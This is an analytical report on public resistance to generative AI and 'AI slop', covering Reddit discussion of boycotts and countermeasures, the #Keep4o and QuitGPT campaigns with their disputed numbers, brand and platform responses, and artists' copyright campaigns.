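
To find posts about taking action against AI, Zhang and colleagues searched all 931,640 posts for 62 terms, which were either names of known tools or general words such as "boycott", "lawsuit" and "opt out". The search returned 23,913 candidates. They then used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to select the posts whose writers proposed, announced, asked about or seriously discussed a concrete action. Its decisions closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 378 posts.

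The model kept 3,312 posts. Of these, 1,678 came from the polarised forums, or 1.0% of the 166,045 posts there. In the general forums the proportion was 0.2%, and more than half of the posts kept from them concerned ways to detect AI-made work. Many of these were about essays and homework, and asking whether a school's AI detector works is very different from protesting.

Zhang and colleagues also listed the tools, services and campaigns that these posts named. Grouped into broad kinds, the mentions look like this:

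| Kind of action | Polarised forums | General forums |
|---|---|---|
| Technical countermeasures against data collection and training | 1,042 | 160 |
| Detecting AI-made work | 81 | 837 |
| Boycotts and moves to other services | 75 | 4 |
| Legal and regulatory steps | 22 | 4 |
| Opting out of training | 12 | 5 |

The table counts a post that named two tools twice and omits posts that named none. Even so, people in the polarised forums who discussed a named action usually discussed a technical countermeasure, which an artist or website owner can use alone. Of the 79 mentions of boycotts and moves, 62 refer to Cara, a social network for artists. QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, appears in 15 posts, and PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, appears in two. Change.org petitions appear in six.

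People also discuss technical countermeasures more often than they report using them. Of the 544 posts in the anti-AI forums about the main kinds of countermeasure, about 320 only discussed the tools, about 167 recommended using one, about 41 gave instructions and the rest were critical. Zhang and colleagues then read 465 discussions of nine tools, including the comments. In 57 of them, somebody claimed to be using one. About 44 of the 57 were in anti-AI forums, which had received more than 114,000 posts.

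Doubt is one reason people stop at this stage. In anti-AI forums, 46% of discussions about newly announced tools included scepticism about the tool. Much of the work also falls to very few people. One small forum exists to promote a single technical countermeasure, and the tool's developer wrote more than half of its posts and nearly a quarter of its comments. Gerbaudo's criticism of leaderless movements fits this forum well.

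### Why the true figure is higher

The 1% figure underestimates how often people discuss action, because the search relied on a list of terms. It found nearly every post about the best-known tools but missed most posts about actions that involve no named tool, such as putting pressure on a company that uses AI. The researchers estimate that it caught only 9% of posts about opting out.

Zhang and colleagues checked for posts the search had missed by having the model read a random sample of 2,000 that the search had passed over. The model found 31 that described an action, or 1.55%. At that rate, the roughly 907,700 posts the search passed over would include about 14,000 describing an action, over four times as many as the search found. Because the sample is small, the number could plausibly be anywhere between 10,000 and 20,000. The sample came from all 25 forums together, so it can't provide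 a separate correction for the polarised ones. If 1.55% of the passed-over posts in those forums also described an action, the share of all their posts about action would be about 2.5%. It may well be higher, since people in those forums discuss action more often.

The terms suited technical tools better than politics. The list did not include "petition", "protest" or "march", or the names PauseAI and QuitGPT. A post about PauseAI was counted only if it also contained a listed word, such as "boycott" or "sue". The two mentions therefore show how rarely PauseAI came up alongside those words, but are weak evidence of how many Reddit users support it.

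People also act without posting about it. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that one technical countermeasure had 250,000 downloads within five days of its release. They also cite Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to websites and said in July 2025 that more than a million customers had chosen to block AI companies' data-collecting software. Yet blocking tools of every kind received only 140 mentions in the posts about action. Cloudflare's customers could block the software with a single click, and the number of people discussing such an easy action doesn't reliably show how many take it. Marching or meeting with a politician takes far more effort, so the gap between talk and action might not be the same there.

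### Abuse and action

Zhang and colleagues also measured how hostile the discussion was. They counted a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Harsh criticism of AI or a company counted only if it was insulting. Three researchers labelled 766 posts by hand, and GPT-5.4-mini, which matched their judgements better than the other models tested, labelled the rest. It classed 30.0% of posts in the polarised forums as toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones.

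The model missed 24 of the 112 posts that people had labelled toxic and wrongly flagged 32 harmless ones. Nine of the missed posts expressed contempt for AI content, often with the word "slop". These errors are too small to explain the sevenfold difference between the two groups of forums. But the groups also differ in size, subject and moderation, so the comparison does not show that disagreement over AI makes people ruder. The Ghibli controversy brought many more posts, but the toxic share stayed between 28% and 32% from February to April 2025.

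Among the 2,464 authors who posted about an action, 27.4% had also posted something toxic, compared with 11.4% of all authors. This doesn't necessarily mean that angrier people are more likely to act, because people who post a lot have more chances to post both about an action and something toxic.

| Posts by the author | Authors | Posted about an action | Toxic at least once, all authors | Toxic at least once, action posters |
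|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128,397 | 0.9% | 7.6% | 8.2% |
| 2–5 | 39,692 | 1.9% | 17.8% | 27.4% |
| 6–20 | 6,195 | 6.2% | 41.4% | 59.8% |
| 21–100 | 892 | 21.0% | 64.3% | 69.5% |
| More than 100 | 70 | 51.4% | 72.9% | 63.9% |

Nearly three-quarters of the people who posted did so only once, one of the largest drop-offs between complaint and action. The most frequent posters were far more likely to have mentioned an action at least once, but writing more posts would account for about that much difference on its own, so it isn't evidence that people grow more committed the longer they stay.

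Zhang and colleagues found that, before any adjustment, action posters' odds of having also posted abuse were three times those of other posters. The ratio fell to 1.41 when they compared people who posted equally often. It fell to 0.69 when those people also had the same main forum, meaning that action posters had about 30% lower odds of having posted abuse. The direction changed because heated forums contain both more abuse and more talk of action. Within one of those forums, the people discussing what to do tend to be among the more civil members.

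Zhang and colleagues suggest that posts about action are often practical exchanges about a tool, which give less occasion for insults. They also found no sign that people progress from abuse to action. Among the 676 authors who posted both, abuse came first about as often as chance would predict. The finding covers all 25 forums, so some of the "action posters" were asking about essay detectors rather than opposing AI.

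Forums differ from individuals in this respect. Members discussed technical countermeasures more in forums where more of the abuse was aimed at people who like AI, and less where more of it was aimed at AI systems and companies. In r/aislop, most of the abuse was aimed at AI companies and AI systems, including the pictures and videos those systems produce. Organised resistance may therefore be less likely to develop in forums where people mainly laugh at bad output than in forums where artists argue with AI users, though the comparison covers only 15 subreddits.

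### Does the hostility put people off?

Some critics think this hostility is losing the opposition public sympathy. Coffin (2026) argues in *Anti-AI's Cultural Moment Is Over* that opponents of AI have begun to treat cruelty as proof of moral conviction and are losing the admiration of people with no stake in the dispute. Coffin's main example is a joke picture posted in a Facebook group about a television comedy. Members attacked the person who posted it for using AI, and one reportedly told that person to kill themselves. The picture was official artwork from the show with a sign added. Coffin also describes Reddit users harassing his brother, a musician, until the brother published studio recordings to prove that people had made the music. Coffin accepts that many opponents of AI do not behave like this.

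The Reddit data support part of the charge. In the anti-AI forums, 29.1% of posts were toxic, and 46.5% of those, or about one post in seven overall, attacked people who use or support AI. Coffin also objects to insults such as "clanker" because they blur the line between abusing a machine and harassing a person. But in r/clankers, 84% of the toxic posts targeted AI systems.

In the forums of AI's supporters, 35.6% of posts were toxic, and two-thirds of those attacked opponents of AI. The difference in toxicity between the two sides is not statistically reliable. Nearly all of the supporters' posts come from one large forum, r/DefendingAIArt. Both sides have also tried to use Reddit's rules against each other. In 2023, moderators of an anti-AI forum announced that they were banning supporters of AI by hand because the bots that usually did it were down. In 2026, a member of a pro-AI forum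 asked why their side had no such bot.

None of this tests Coffin's central claim, which is about bystanders. Zhang and colleagues studied posts rather than readers' reactions, and they left out comments, where the kind of abuse Coffin describes took place. The share of toxic posts has been fairly steady since 2024 while the forums grew quickly, so hostility has not stopped people from joining the argument, though it may have put off others who never posted. A bystander who sees an insult on Facebook also has no way of knowing that the people discussing practical steps are usually more polite.

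### A hashtag with one demand

The #Keep4o protest of August 2025 shows what a hashtag can achieve under better conditions. Its supporters did not oppose AI. On 6–7 August OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o, which many relied on for work or regarded as a friend. Protests and petitions began within hours. Within days OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the complaints, and the company brought GPT-4o back as an option.

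Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected the 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. They came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it, for instance in creative work. Lai found that the loss of choice helped turn these private grievances into a shared claim about users' rights. One user wrote, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel."

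The protest therefore did not need a huge number of posts. Its 1,482 posts in nine days come to about 165 a day, compared with about 13 a day for #aislop in Brand24's collection. The two counts used different methods, so they are only roughly comparable, but neither hashtag was large by X's standards. #Keep4o differed from #aislop more in its aim than in its size. Everyone who used it could name the company responsible and the decision they wanted it to reverse. Many were paying customers who could cancel, and some threatened to move to a rival such as Google's Gemini.

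Lai's study does not establish that the hashtag alone caused OpenAI to reverse its decision, because users also complained elsewhere and newspapers covered the story. The concession was also easy to make, since OpenAI only had to restore access to a model it already had and could withdraw it again later. Users of #AISlop do not share a comparable request. Some want a "not interested" button that works, others want payment for artists, and others want generative AI to disappear. No single company could grant all three.

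## Pressure on brands, platforms and AI companies

People who dislike AI slop usually have less leverage than the #Keep4o protesters did, because they don't pay for the videos in their feeds and often can't tell who made them. They can still pressure brands, platforms and AI developers in several ways, and each would leave different evidence if it worked.

| Pressure | How it reaches the company | What would show that it worked |
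|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Customers, staff or investors think worse of the company | It withdraws something or changes a policy, and the people who decided cite the criticism |
| Lost sales | Buyers refuse AI-made goods | Those goods sell worse than similar ones made without AI |
| Users leaving | People delete an app or cancel a subscription | The number of active or paying users drops below its earlier trend and stays there |
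| Complaints through the platform | People hide, report or filter posts | They, or users in general, then see less slop |

A burst of angry posts may lead to any of these results, but a company can also wait for it to pass.

### Three adverts, one withdrawal

In November 2024 Coca-Cola released three AI-generated adverts for its Christmas campaign. Viewers and artists criticised them immediately, and Alex Hirsch, the creator of the animated series *Gravity Falls*, attacked the company for not employing human artists. Coca-Cola defended the adverts as combining human creativity and technology, and it used AI for its Christmas adverts again in 2025.

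In December 2025, McDonald's in the Netherlands released an AI-generated advert, *It's the Most Terrible Time of the Year*, that many viewers found cynical. In response, the company turned off comments on YouTube and then took the video down, though copies stayed online. Two months later, the vodka brand Svedka showed an AI-generated advert during the Super Bowl and defended it.

McDonald's may simply have faced more anger, but nobody appears to have published comparable counts for the three campaigns. Mentions of "AI slop" peaked after McDonald's withdrew the Dutch advert, so that peak can't have forced the decision.

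The advert's message probably mattered. Someone with no opinion about AI could still dislike a film about how terrible Christmas is, whereas Hirsch's complaint about Coca-Cola was about how the company made its films. Timing may have mattered too. A Christmas advert runs for weeks, so withdrawing it early spares the company some embarrassment. By the time people complain about a Super Bowl advert, most of its audience has already seen it.

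McDonald's also made a much smaller concession than Coca-Cola's critics wanted. Removing one film in one country did not commit it to stop using AI, whereas Coca-Cola's critics wanted the company to change how it makes adverts. Coca-Cola's decision to use AI again suggests that it had seen no damage large enough to worry it, although sales figures might not show an advert's effect because so much else affects how much cola people buy at Christmas.

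### When organisations give way

Three adverts are too few to establish a pattern. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of an organisation that built, used or governed an AI system. The cases came from academic studies, news reports and a public database of AI incidents. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12, mostly because the first had missed some of the evidence, and settled these by discussion.

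In 16 of the 43 cases, the listed outcomes include the organisation abandoning the system or practice. That isn't a success rate, since the researchers chose well-documented, prominent disputes. They were looking for what helped a challenge succeed, and identified five factors:

- whether people could document the harm and trace it to someone;
- whether those affected formed a coalition and attracted publicity;
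- what giving way would cost the organisation, and whether it had an alternative ready;
- whether a court or regulator could enforce a change;
- how the challengers framed the problem.

The British exam results of August 2020 had most of these. An algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, students could see what had happened to them, and teachers' assessments were available as a replacement. The government reversed its decision within days. Stanford's hospital did the same that December, after its algorithm left frontline staff out of the first round of Covid vaccinations.

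Publicity alone achieved much less. Google's employees helped end its work on Project Maven, a US military AI contract, but their later protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, failed. Pi and colleagues point out that the Nimbus contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services. They also list two challenges to AI developers that achieved little or nothing: the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and an activist's hunger strike against the AI company Anthropic. In both cases, the protesters feared mostly future harms and demanded changes to the developers' core business.

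Nobody has yet tested these explanations on cases other than the ones that suggested them, but they fit the adverts fairly well. McDonald's was clearly responsible for its film and could easily show another one. Most complaints about slop have no such target, because the harm consists of millions of small irritations and the blame is shared by the person who posted a video, the company whose software generated it and the platform that recommended it.

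Pi and colleagues left out general online discussion because it made no actionable demand of anyone in particular. The #AISlop hashtag would not have qualified for their study, but a petition or lawsuit that grew out of it could have.

### Where buyers have to pay

Sales can be a better sign than views of whether people want AI-generated content, because people who watch a slop video in disgust still add to its views. CGTrader, an online marketplace for 3D models used by game developers, film editors and owners of 3D printers, provides a rare example. *The Economy Has Spoken* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that AI-generated 3D models made up one in six of CGTrader's listings but brought in only $1 of every $90 in revenue.

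At those rates, the average model made without AI earned about 18 times as much as the average AI-generated one. Part of the gap could be because the AI models were priced lower, or were newer and had less time to sell. A customer who wants an AI model can also generate one at home.

The buyers' reasons had more to do with quality than protest. In CGTrader's customer survey, 20% had tried AI and found it not good enough, and only 4% of those who bought models for 3D printing said it worked well. A flaw that nobody notices in a picture can ruin a printed object. Unlike boycotters, many of these customers might start buying AI-generated models if the tools improve. CGTrader also said that uploads of AI-generated models were growing faster than purchases, so sales may also be rising, but more slowly.

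Tangermann's conclusion that slop has almost no economic value holds for this marketplace, but not for social media, where viewers watch for free and advertisers pay for their attention. A YouTube channel can therefore profit from slop that few people would buy.

### Labels, filters and a slop button

Platforms have responded to complaints mostly by giving users more information or settings. TikTok introduced labels for AI-generated content in 2023. In October 2025 Pinterest let users reduce the amount of AI content in some categories, and TikTok added a similar control a month later. In January 2026 YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, listed reducing slop among the company's priorities for the year. LinkedIn has given users a button marked "Seems like AI slop". Meta, by contrast, treats slop like any other content.

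Labels identify AI-generated content but leave it in the feed. Filters can remove it, but only for people who find the setting, and only if the platform recognises the content as AI-generated. Changing what YouTube recommends or pays for could affect all viewers, including toddlers too young to set a filter.

No published study appears to show that any of this reduced the amount of slop people see. To find out, researchers could record a representative group's feeds before and after a change and compare them with the feeds of similar people who did not get the change. They could test a filter by switching it on for a randomly chosen half of the group. The platforms are best placed to run such tests and may have done so privately.

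The New York Times investigation of children's videos came out in March 2026, two months after Mohan's statement, and its journalists still reached a feed full of AI-generated video within minutes. This shows that YouTube had plenty left to remove, but it doesn't prove that the company's efforts failed. Two months is a short time, and the journalists had no earlier measurement for comparison.

LinkedIn's button at least lets people identify slop as the problem. "Not interested", which many Reddit users believed had no effect on slop, could mean that someone is tired of the topic. But people will also press a slop button on human work that they dislike or wrongly think is AI-generated, as critics did with the real Monet. LinkedIn could check for this by comparing reported posts with posts whose origin it knows. The number of reports would measure people's annoyance, but LinkedIn would still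 have to act on it.

Pi and colleagues describe how organisations often respond to a challenge by making small adjustments that leave the disputed system largely in place. An optional filter can be one of these adjustments if the platform keeps recommending slop to everyone who hasn't switched it on. It can also be a sensible compromise, since some people like slop and would object to a ban.

### "Microslop"

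In late December 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that people needed to get beyond arguments about "slop vs sophistication". Many readers took this as a request to stop saying "slop", and social media users replied by calling the company "Microslop".

People began using the nickname to complain about Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft has been building into Windows. This extended the meaning of "slop" from bad content to software features that people had not asked for. The extension is natural, since Willison had already used the word for AI output that people did not ask for.

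The nickname is also an example of anger that is easy to see but hard to measure. Nadella's remark probably reached more people because of the joke. But many people use Windows because their employer chose it, and they can mock Microsoft without costing it a sale. Evidence that the nickname mattered would have to come from customers who left, or from Microsoft staff who say the mockery changed a decision.

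### QuitGPT: a donation and a military contract

QuitGPT asks people to stop using ChatGPT, an action that OpenAI can count. The campaign began after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump. QuitGPT's organisers told the story in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information. They said they thought the donation should have been a huge story and began telling friends, who were quick to say they would switch to another chatbot. They said their first Instagram post about it received 20 million views.

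QuitGPT's organisers call themselves democracy activists. An early version of their website also objected to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) using an OpenAI model to screen job applicants' résumés, and cited ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health and the environmental cost of data centres. The boycott would end, however, when OpenAI's executives stopped giving money to Trump, the Republicans and a political fund that opposes AI regulation. Around this time, organisers said that more than 17,000 people had signed pledges on the site, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

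The campaign took off at the end of February 2026. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had been negotiating with the US Department of Defense for guarantees that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human control. The talks collapsed on 27 February, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement with the department, as Euronews (2026) reported. The agreement gave OpenAI's critics a second grievance, and they could now point to a competitor that appeared to have refused what OpenAI accepted.

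### How many people left?

QuitGPT's totals grew quickly, but they did not all count the same thing. In early March, FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported the campaign's figure of 2.5 million people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported the campaign website's claim that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions. In *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers gave a total of 4.5 million.

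| Claimed number | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | TechRadar | Pledges by people who had cancelled or said they would |
| 1.5 million | MediaPost | Cancelled paid subscriptions |
| 2.5 million | FOX 13 News | People who cancelled, pledged or shared |
| 4.5 million | *Raving Against the Machine* | People who joined through social media or the petition |
| 200,000 | *Raving Against the Machine* | Cancelled subscriptions that organisers think they directly caused |

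The introduction to the Psst.org interview presents the largest of these figures as more than four million people who cancelled their subscriptions, but in the interview itself the organisers estimated 200,000 cancellations. According to another early copy of QuitGPT's website, its counter included anyone who had shared the campaign on social media or joined on the site. The four million figure is therefore best understood as a measure of support and publicity. One person may have been counted several times, and someone who shared a post may never have paid for ChatGPT or even used it.

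The 1.5 million and 200,000 figures are also hard to reconcile, unless the larger one includes people who left without the campaign's help or only promised to leave. The organisers estimated that their cancellations had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time, so this estimate can't be an observed fall in share price. It is about 31 times the annual revenue from 200,000 subscriptions at $20 a month, so the organisers may have multiplied lost revenue by the kind of ratio investors use to value a fast-growing company.

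US users uninstalled ChatGPT far more often than usual after the announcement, according to independent estimates from Sensor Tower, an app analytics company. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that uninstalls rose 295% in one day, on Saturday 28 February, and averaged 200% above the previous month's level over the first four days. One-star reviews rose 775% that Saturday, and on 2 March Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

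A threefold or fourfold rise in uninstalls can still involve few people if hardly anyone normally uninstalls the app. The number of active users is a better measure of how many people left. ChatGPT's US daily users fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but people may well use it less at weekends. Lee found that the number of daily users was only 2% below the previous week's level. Visits to the website fell by 17%, though according to the dates given, that figure compares a Sunday with a Monday. Worldwide, the app's daily users rose by 3% on the Monday.

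The reaction lasted longer than a weekend. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) cited Sensor Tower figures showing uninstalls 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April. ChatGPT had many more users than a year earlier, so some increase was likely even without a boycott, but that wouldn't explain why the increase was so much larger in March than in April.

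Claude's growth is weaker evidence that people left ChatGPT. The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed representative samples of US adults three times in March and early April. The share who had used Claude in the past week went from 3.0% to 4.4% and then 4.3%. The first survey took place after the military agreement, so there is no earlier baseline. The rise was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing ten services.

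People can also add one chatbot without dropping another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that only 17.6% of survey respondents used a single AI platform. Eleven of the 14 who had made Claude their main tool had come from ChatGPT, but the sample is small and some may have kept using both. Using several chatbots makes it easier to join a boycott and also to abandon it. A user who deleted ChatGPT in March could be back by May.

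The direct cost to OpenAI was probably small. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* put ChatGPT's audience at around 900 million weekly users, about 50 million of whom paid. Even if all 4.5 million supporters had been weekly users and had left, ChatGPT would have lost 0.5% of its audience. The organisers' figure of 200,000 cancellations would be 0.4% of subscribers. At $20 a month, that would cost OpenAI about $48 million a year, compared with annualised revenue of more than $20 billion. If 1.5 million people really had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost 3% of its subscribers, enough for executives to notice.

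### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI changed its agreement with the Department of War within days. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the original contract, which let the military use the company's AI for "all lawful purposes", subject to conditions. One condition ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording that bars the military from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The new wording also covers personal information that the government buys from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

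Axios' *Scoop* (2026) linked the change to the widespread backlash, although the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language. Altman admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Capacity's *OpenAI CEO updates 'opportunistic and sloppy' Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Outsiders rarely get much stronger evidence that criticism moved a company, but it doesn't show how much QuitGPT contributed, because journalists and other critics also attacked the agreement.

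The concession was limited. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for argument about incidental surveillance, and The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's muddled explanations had raised more questions about how far it would go for the government. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, noted that Altman had mentioned no change on autonomous weapons, the other main issue in Anthropic's dispute. The contract bars the AI from directing such weapons independently only where law or policy already requires human control. Before the amendment, OpenAI had answered this concern by arguing that its models run only in the cloud and that fully autonomous weapons would need them on the device.

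Conceding on surveillance was also easy. OpenAI said the military already regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it, so neither side had to give up anything it admitted wanting. QuitGPT's original demand, an end to the political donations, would have required a bigger concession from executives. In the Psst.org interview, the organisers were still making that demand and had added mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons to their conditions for ending the boycott.

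### Was QuitGPT about slop?

Slop played almost no part in QuitGPT's origin. Its early website used the word once, in a complaint about advertising, which it warned would turn ChatGPT into "marketing slop". The site recommended other chatbots, including Claude and Google's Gemini, which can also produce slop. The organisers said in *Raving Against the Machine* that they were not an anti-AI movement.

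The organisers later used the word "slop" more routinely. They started QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign backed by more than 50 groups that asks politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, the political fund that opposes AI regulation. Its petition, Action Network's *No AI money in politics*, complains of a "tsunami of AI slop" in people's feeds, pressure to use AI at work, and data centres built without residents' consent. The campaign still targets election money, and the organisers seem to have added slop because readers would recognise it. This suggests that the backlash gave existing campaigns useful material, but it doesn't show that the backlash started this one.

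QuitGPT's organisers explained its growth with a rule from the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, that the best boycotts are narrow and easy. MediaPost, however, argued that boycotts seldom work even when consumers understand the product and have alternatives, and that most AI users lack both that understanding and alternatives. The users surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* did have alternatives, but people who answer questions about several chatbots may know the market better than most users.

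In September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a much broader boycott. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argued that the leading companies were doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent and had no serious plan to manage the risks. People who follow QuitGPT can switch to Gemini, but Marcus's readers would have to give up generative AI altogether, at work and at home, because of a danger that many of them can't see. His case rests on safety, which is further evidence that calls to stop using AI often start from concerns other than slop.

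### Is it any use to shame people who use AI?

In *Why shaming people about AI slop isn't enough to stop Big AI*, the technologist and blogger Anil Dash (2026) thinks that much of the anger is aimed at the wrong people. He shares the critics' dislike of the large AI companies and accepts that stigma has worked in creative circles, where many people feel betrayed when they learn that AI made something they liked. But he argues that stigma can't stop the companies, because they earn as much from customers who are embarrassed about using AI as from those who are proud of it.

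Dash's main example is Facebook. Activists spent years making people ashamed to use it, but some people still have accounts, even if they sound apologetic about it. He tells a similar story about #DeleteUber, a 2017 campaign against the ride-hailing company. It briefly frightened Uber's leaders, but they adapted and most people forgot why they had been angry. Dash says that technology companies have "priced the costs of shame into their business plans". Criticizing individual users mostly teaches them to keep quiet about what they use.

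Dash suggests that critics of AI could listen to slop makers and offer them something better, a community with tools that its members own. He admires a video in which Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, went to an area that had swung towards Trump, asked people why they had voted as they did, and listened without arguing. He says critics have failed to take this approach out of laziness and arrogance, since it is easier to mock someone's ugly picture and collect praise from friends.

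Some readers respond to this argument by accusing Dash of loving AI, which he finds odd after his decades of criticising technology executives. A better reply is that shame may work on some uses of AI and not on others. A brand that advertises to millions can't hide its use of AI as easily as a person who asks a chatbot for help with a letter, and McDonald's did withdraw its film. Dash's own account of Uber also includes a moment when the company was frightened. If campaigners had made a specific demand then, they might have won a permanent concession.

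Dash also seems too optimistic about the people who make slop. He doubts that anyone would refuse a community and tools that help them "make something amazing". But the stay-at-home mother who makes AI videos because it is better than delivering food wants income. She might accept a better tool, but she would still need something that pays as well as posting slop. Changing what YouTube and Facebook pay for would affect her more than insults or encouragement.

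QuitGPT shows both the appeal and the difficulty of Dash's advice. Its organisers offered people alternatives to ChatGPT instead of scolding them for having used it, and friends who heard about the donation were willing to switch at once. But most of the well-known alternatives belonged to other large AI companies. Although the site also suggested Confer, a chatbot designed for privacy, Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart that weekend.

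## Artists and the Stealing Isn't Innovation campaign

Artists began organising against generative AI in 2022, mainly because developers had trained it on enormous numbers of pictures taken from the internet without asking or paying the people who made them. Most people who call a picture slop mean that it is bad, but artists often also mean that it came from a system built on stolen work.

The complaint that AI images are bad is separate from the complaint that models are trained on artists' work without permission. A model trained only on licensed photographs can still draw a cat with human hands, and beautiful images can come from a model trained on copied paintings. Better technology might resolve the complaint about quality without addressing the one about copying.

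Only the complaint about training is easy to turn into a legal demand. Copyright lets the owner of a work decide who may copy it, with some exceptions, and developers copy works to train their models. An artist can therefore sue a company for copying a particular work and seek a remedy such as damages. But people have no legal right to avoid seeing bad pictures. A law against such pictures would require an official to judge their quality, and in the US it would almost certainly violate the First Amendment.

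Copyright also protects only particular works, not styles, so an illustrator may have no claim over a new picture that merely resembles their work. Image companies rely on this distinction. EVOX Productions has sued several of them over about 104,000 of its car photographs. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reported that the three companies asked the court to dismiss the claims in October 2026. They argued that their systems' outputs copied only a photographic "look", that training was fair use and that EVOX had sued too late.

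### Organising before "slop" was a common word

The first protests took place on the sites where artists showed their work. In November 2022 the online gallery DeviantArt launched an image generator, and members had to opt out if they did not want AI developers to train on their pictures. Members objected, and DeviantArt quickly reversed the default. A month later, artists on ArtStation, where many illustrators for games and films keep their portfolios, filled the site with copies of an image of the letters "AI" crossed out.

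David Holz, the founder of Midjourney, told Forbes that the company had not asked artists for permission. Berger (2024), writing in Fortune, quoted his explanation that nobody could really collect a hundred million images and know where they all came from.

In January 2023, a group of artists filed the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. Later that year, Hollywood writers and actors went on strike, partly to demand limits on AI.

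Other artists moved to Cara, a social network and portfolio site founded by the photographer Jingna Zhang that does not accept AI-generated pictures. In June 2024, after artists learned that Meta planned to train AI on public Instagram posts, Cara grew from about 40,000 users to more than 650,000 in roughly a week. It was still tiny compared with Instagram, where artists' customers were. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) presents Cara as both a replacement for sites such as DeviantArt and an attempt to build an artistic community on different terms.

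Open letters grew over the same period. In April 2024 musicians including Billie Eilish and Jon Bon Jovi accused some developers of using AI to "sabotage creativity". That October Ed Newton-Rex, a British composer who had held senior jobs at AI and music companies, published a one-sentence statement calling unlicensed training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works". The British Copyright Council put the number of signatories at more than 31,000.

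Newton-Rex also opposed a UK government plan to let AI companies use creative work unless its owner opted out. He had run opt-out schemes himself, and told The Guardian that most people miss even the best ones because they never hear about them or overlook the email (The Art Newspaper, 2024).

The slop backlash cannot have started the artists' movement, because the protests on DeviantArt and ArtStation, the class action and the Hollywood strikes all came before "slop" was a common word. Cara's surge coincided with the word's spread, but the immediate cause was Meta's training policy.

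### What Stealing Isn't Innovation asks for

The Human Artistry Campaign, the coalition behind Stealing Isn't Innovation, also predates the backlash. It began on 16 March 2023 at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas, according to APA, a photographers' association that joined it. Its roughly 40 founding members included the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies. Hypebot's *Human Artistry Campaign offers a positive roadmap for AI development* called the coalition unusual. Unions and record companies often negotiate against each other.

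The coalition decides by consensus and has no chief executive. TheWrap's *Creators Now Have a Voice to Counter AI* reported that the coalition hired Moiya McTier, an astrophysicist and folk artist, in 2023 to explain its position in public. By early 2026 it had more than 180 member organisations.

The Human Artistry Campaign launched Stealing Isn't Innovation on 22 January 2026, with full-page newspaper advertisements and a coordinated day of posting. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, invited its members to post the campaign's graphics and told them to expect a "visual traffic jam of static" across creators' accounts, representing a future without human creativity. script.ie's *Human Artistry Campaign* (2026) described the launch as a partnership with The New York Times and other media organisations. The newspaper has a direct interest in the issue because it sued OpenAI in 2023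 for training on its articles.

The Stealing Isn't Innovation campaign was organized very differently from #AISlop. Professional bodies wrote the message, supplied the pictures, chose the date and contacted their own members. These coordinators had been at work for almost three years, although IBTimes UK described individual concern over copyright turning into a coordinated statement.

In a short statement, the signatories accuse some of the biggest technology companies of using American creators' work without permission or regard for copyright law, which they call "theft – plain and simple" (The A.V. Club, *Vince Gilligan, R.E.M, 700 other artists sign open letter condemning AI "theft"*). They then praise AI companies that have signed licensing deals. The statement ends with the claim that "it is possible to have it all", meaning advanced AI and respect for creators' rights (Complete Music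 Update, 2026), so people who are enthusiastic about AI can also sign it.

The launch announcement adds a right to refuse, so creators could license particular uses of their work for payment or keep it out of training altogether. Newton-Rex's objection to opting out does not apply here, because he was criticising a system that assumes creators consent unless they object.

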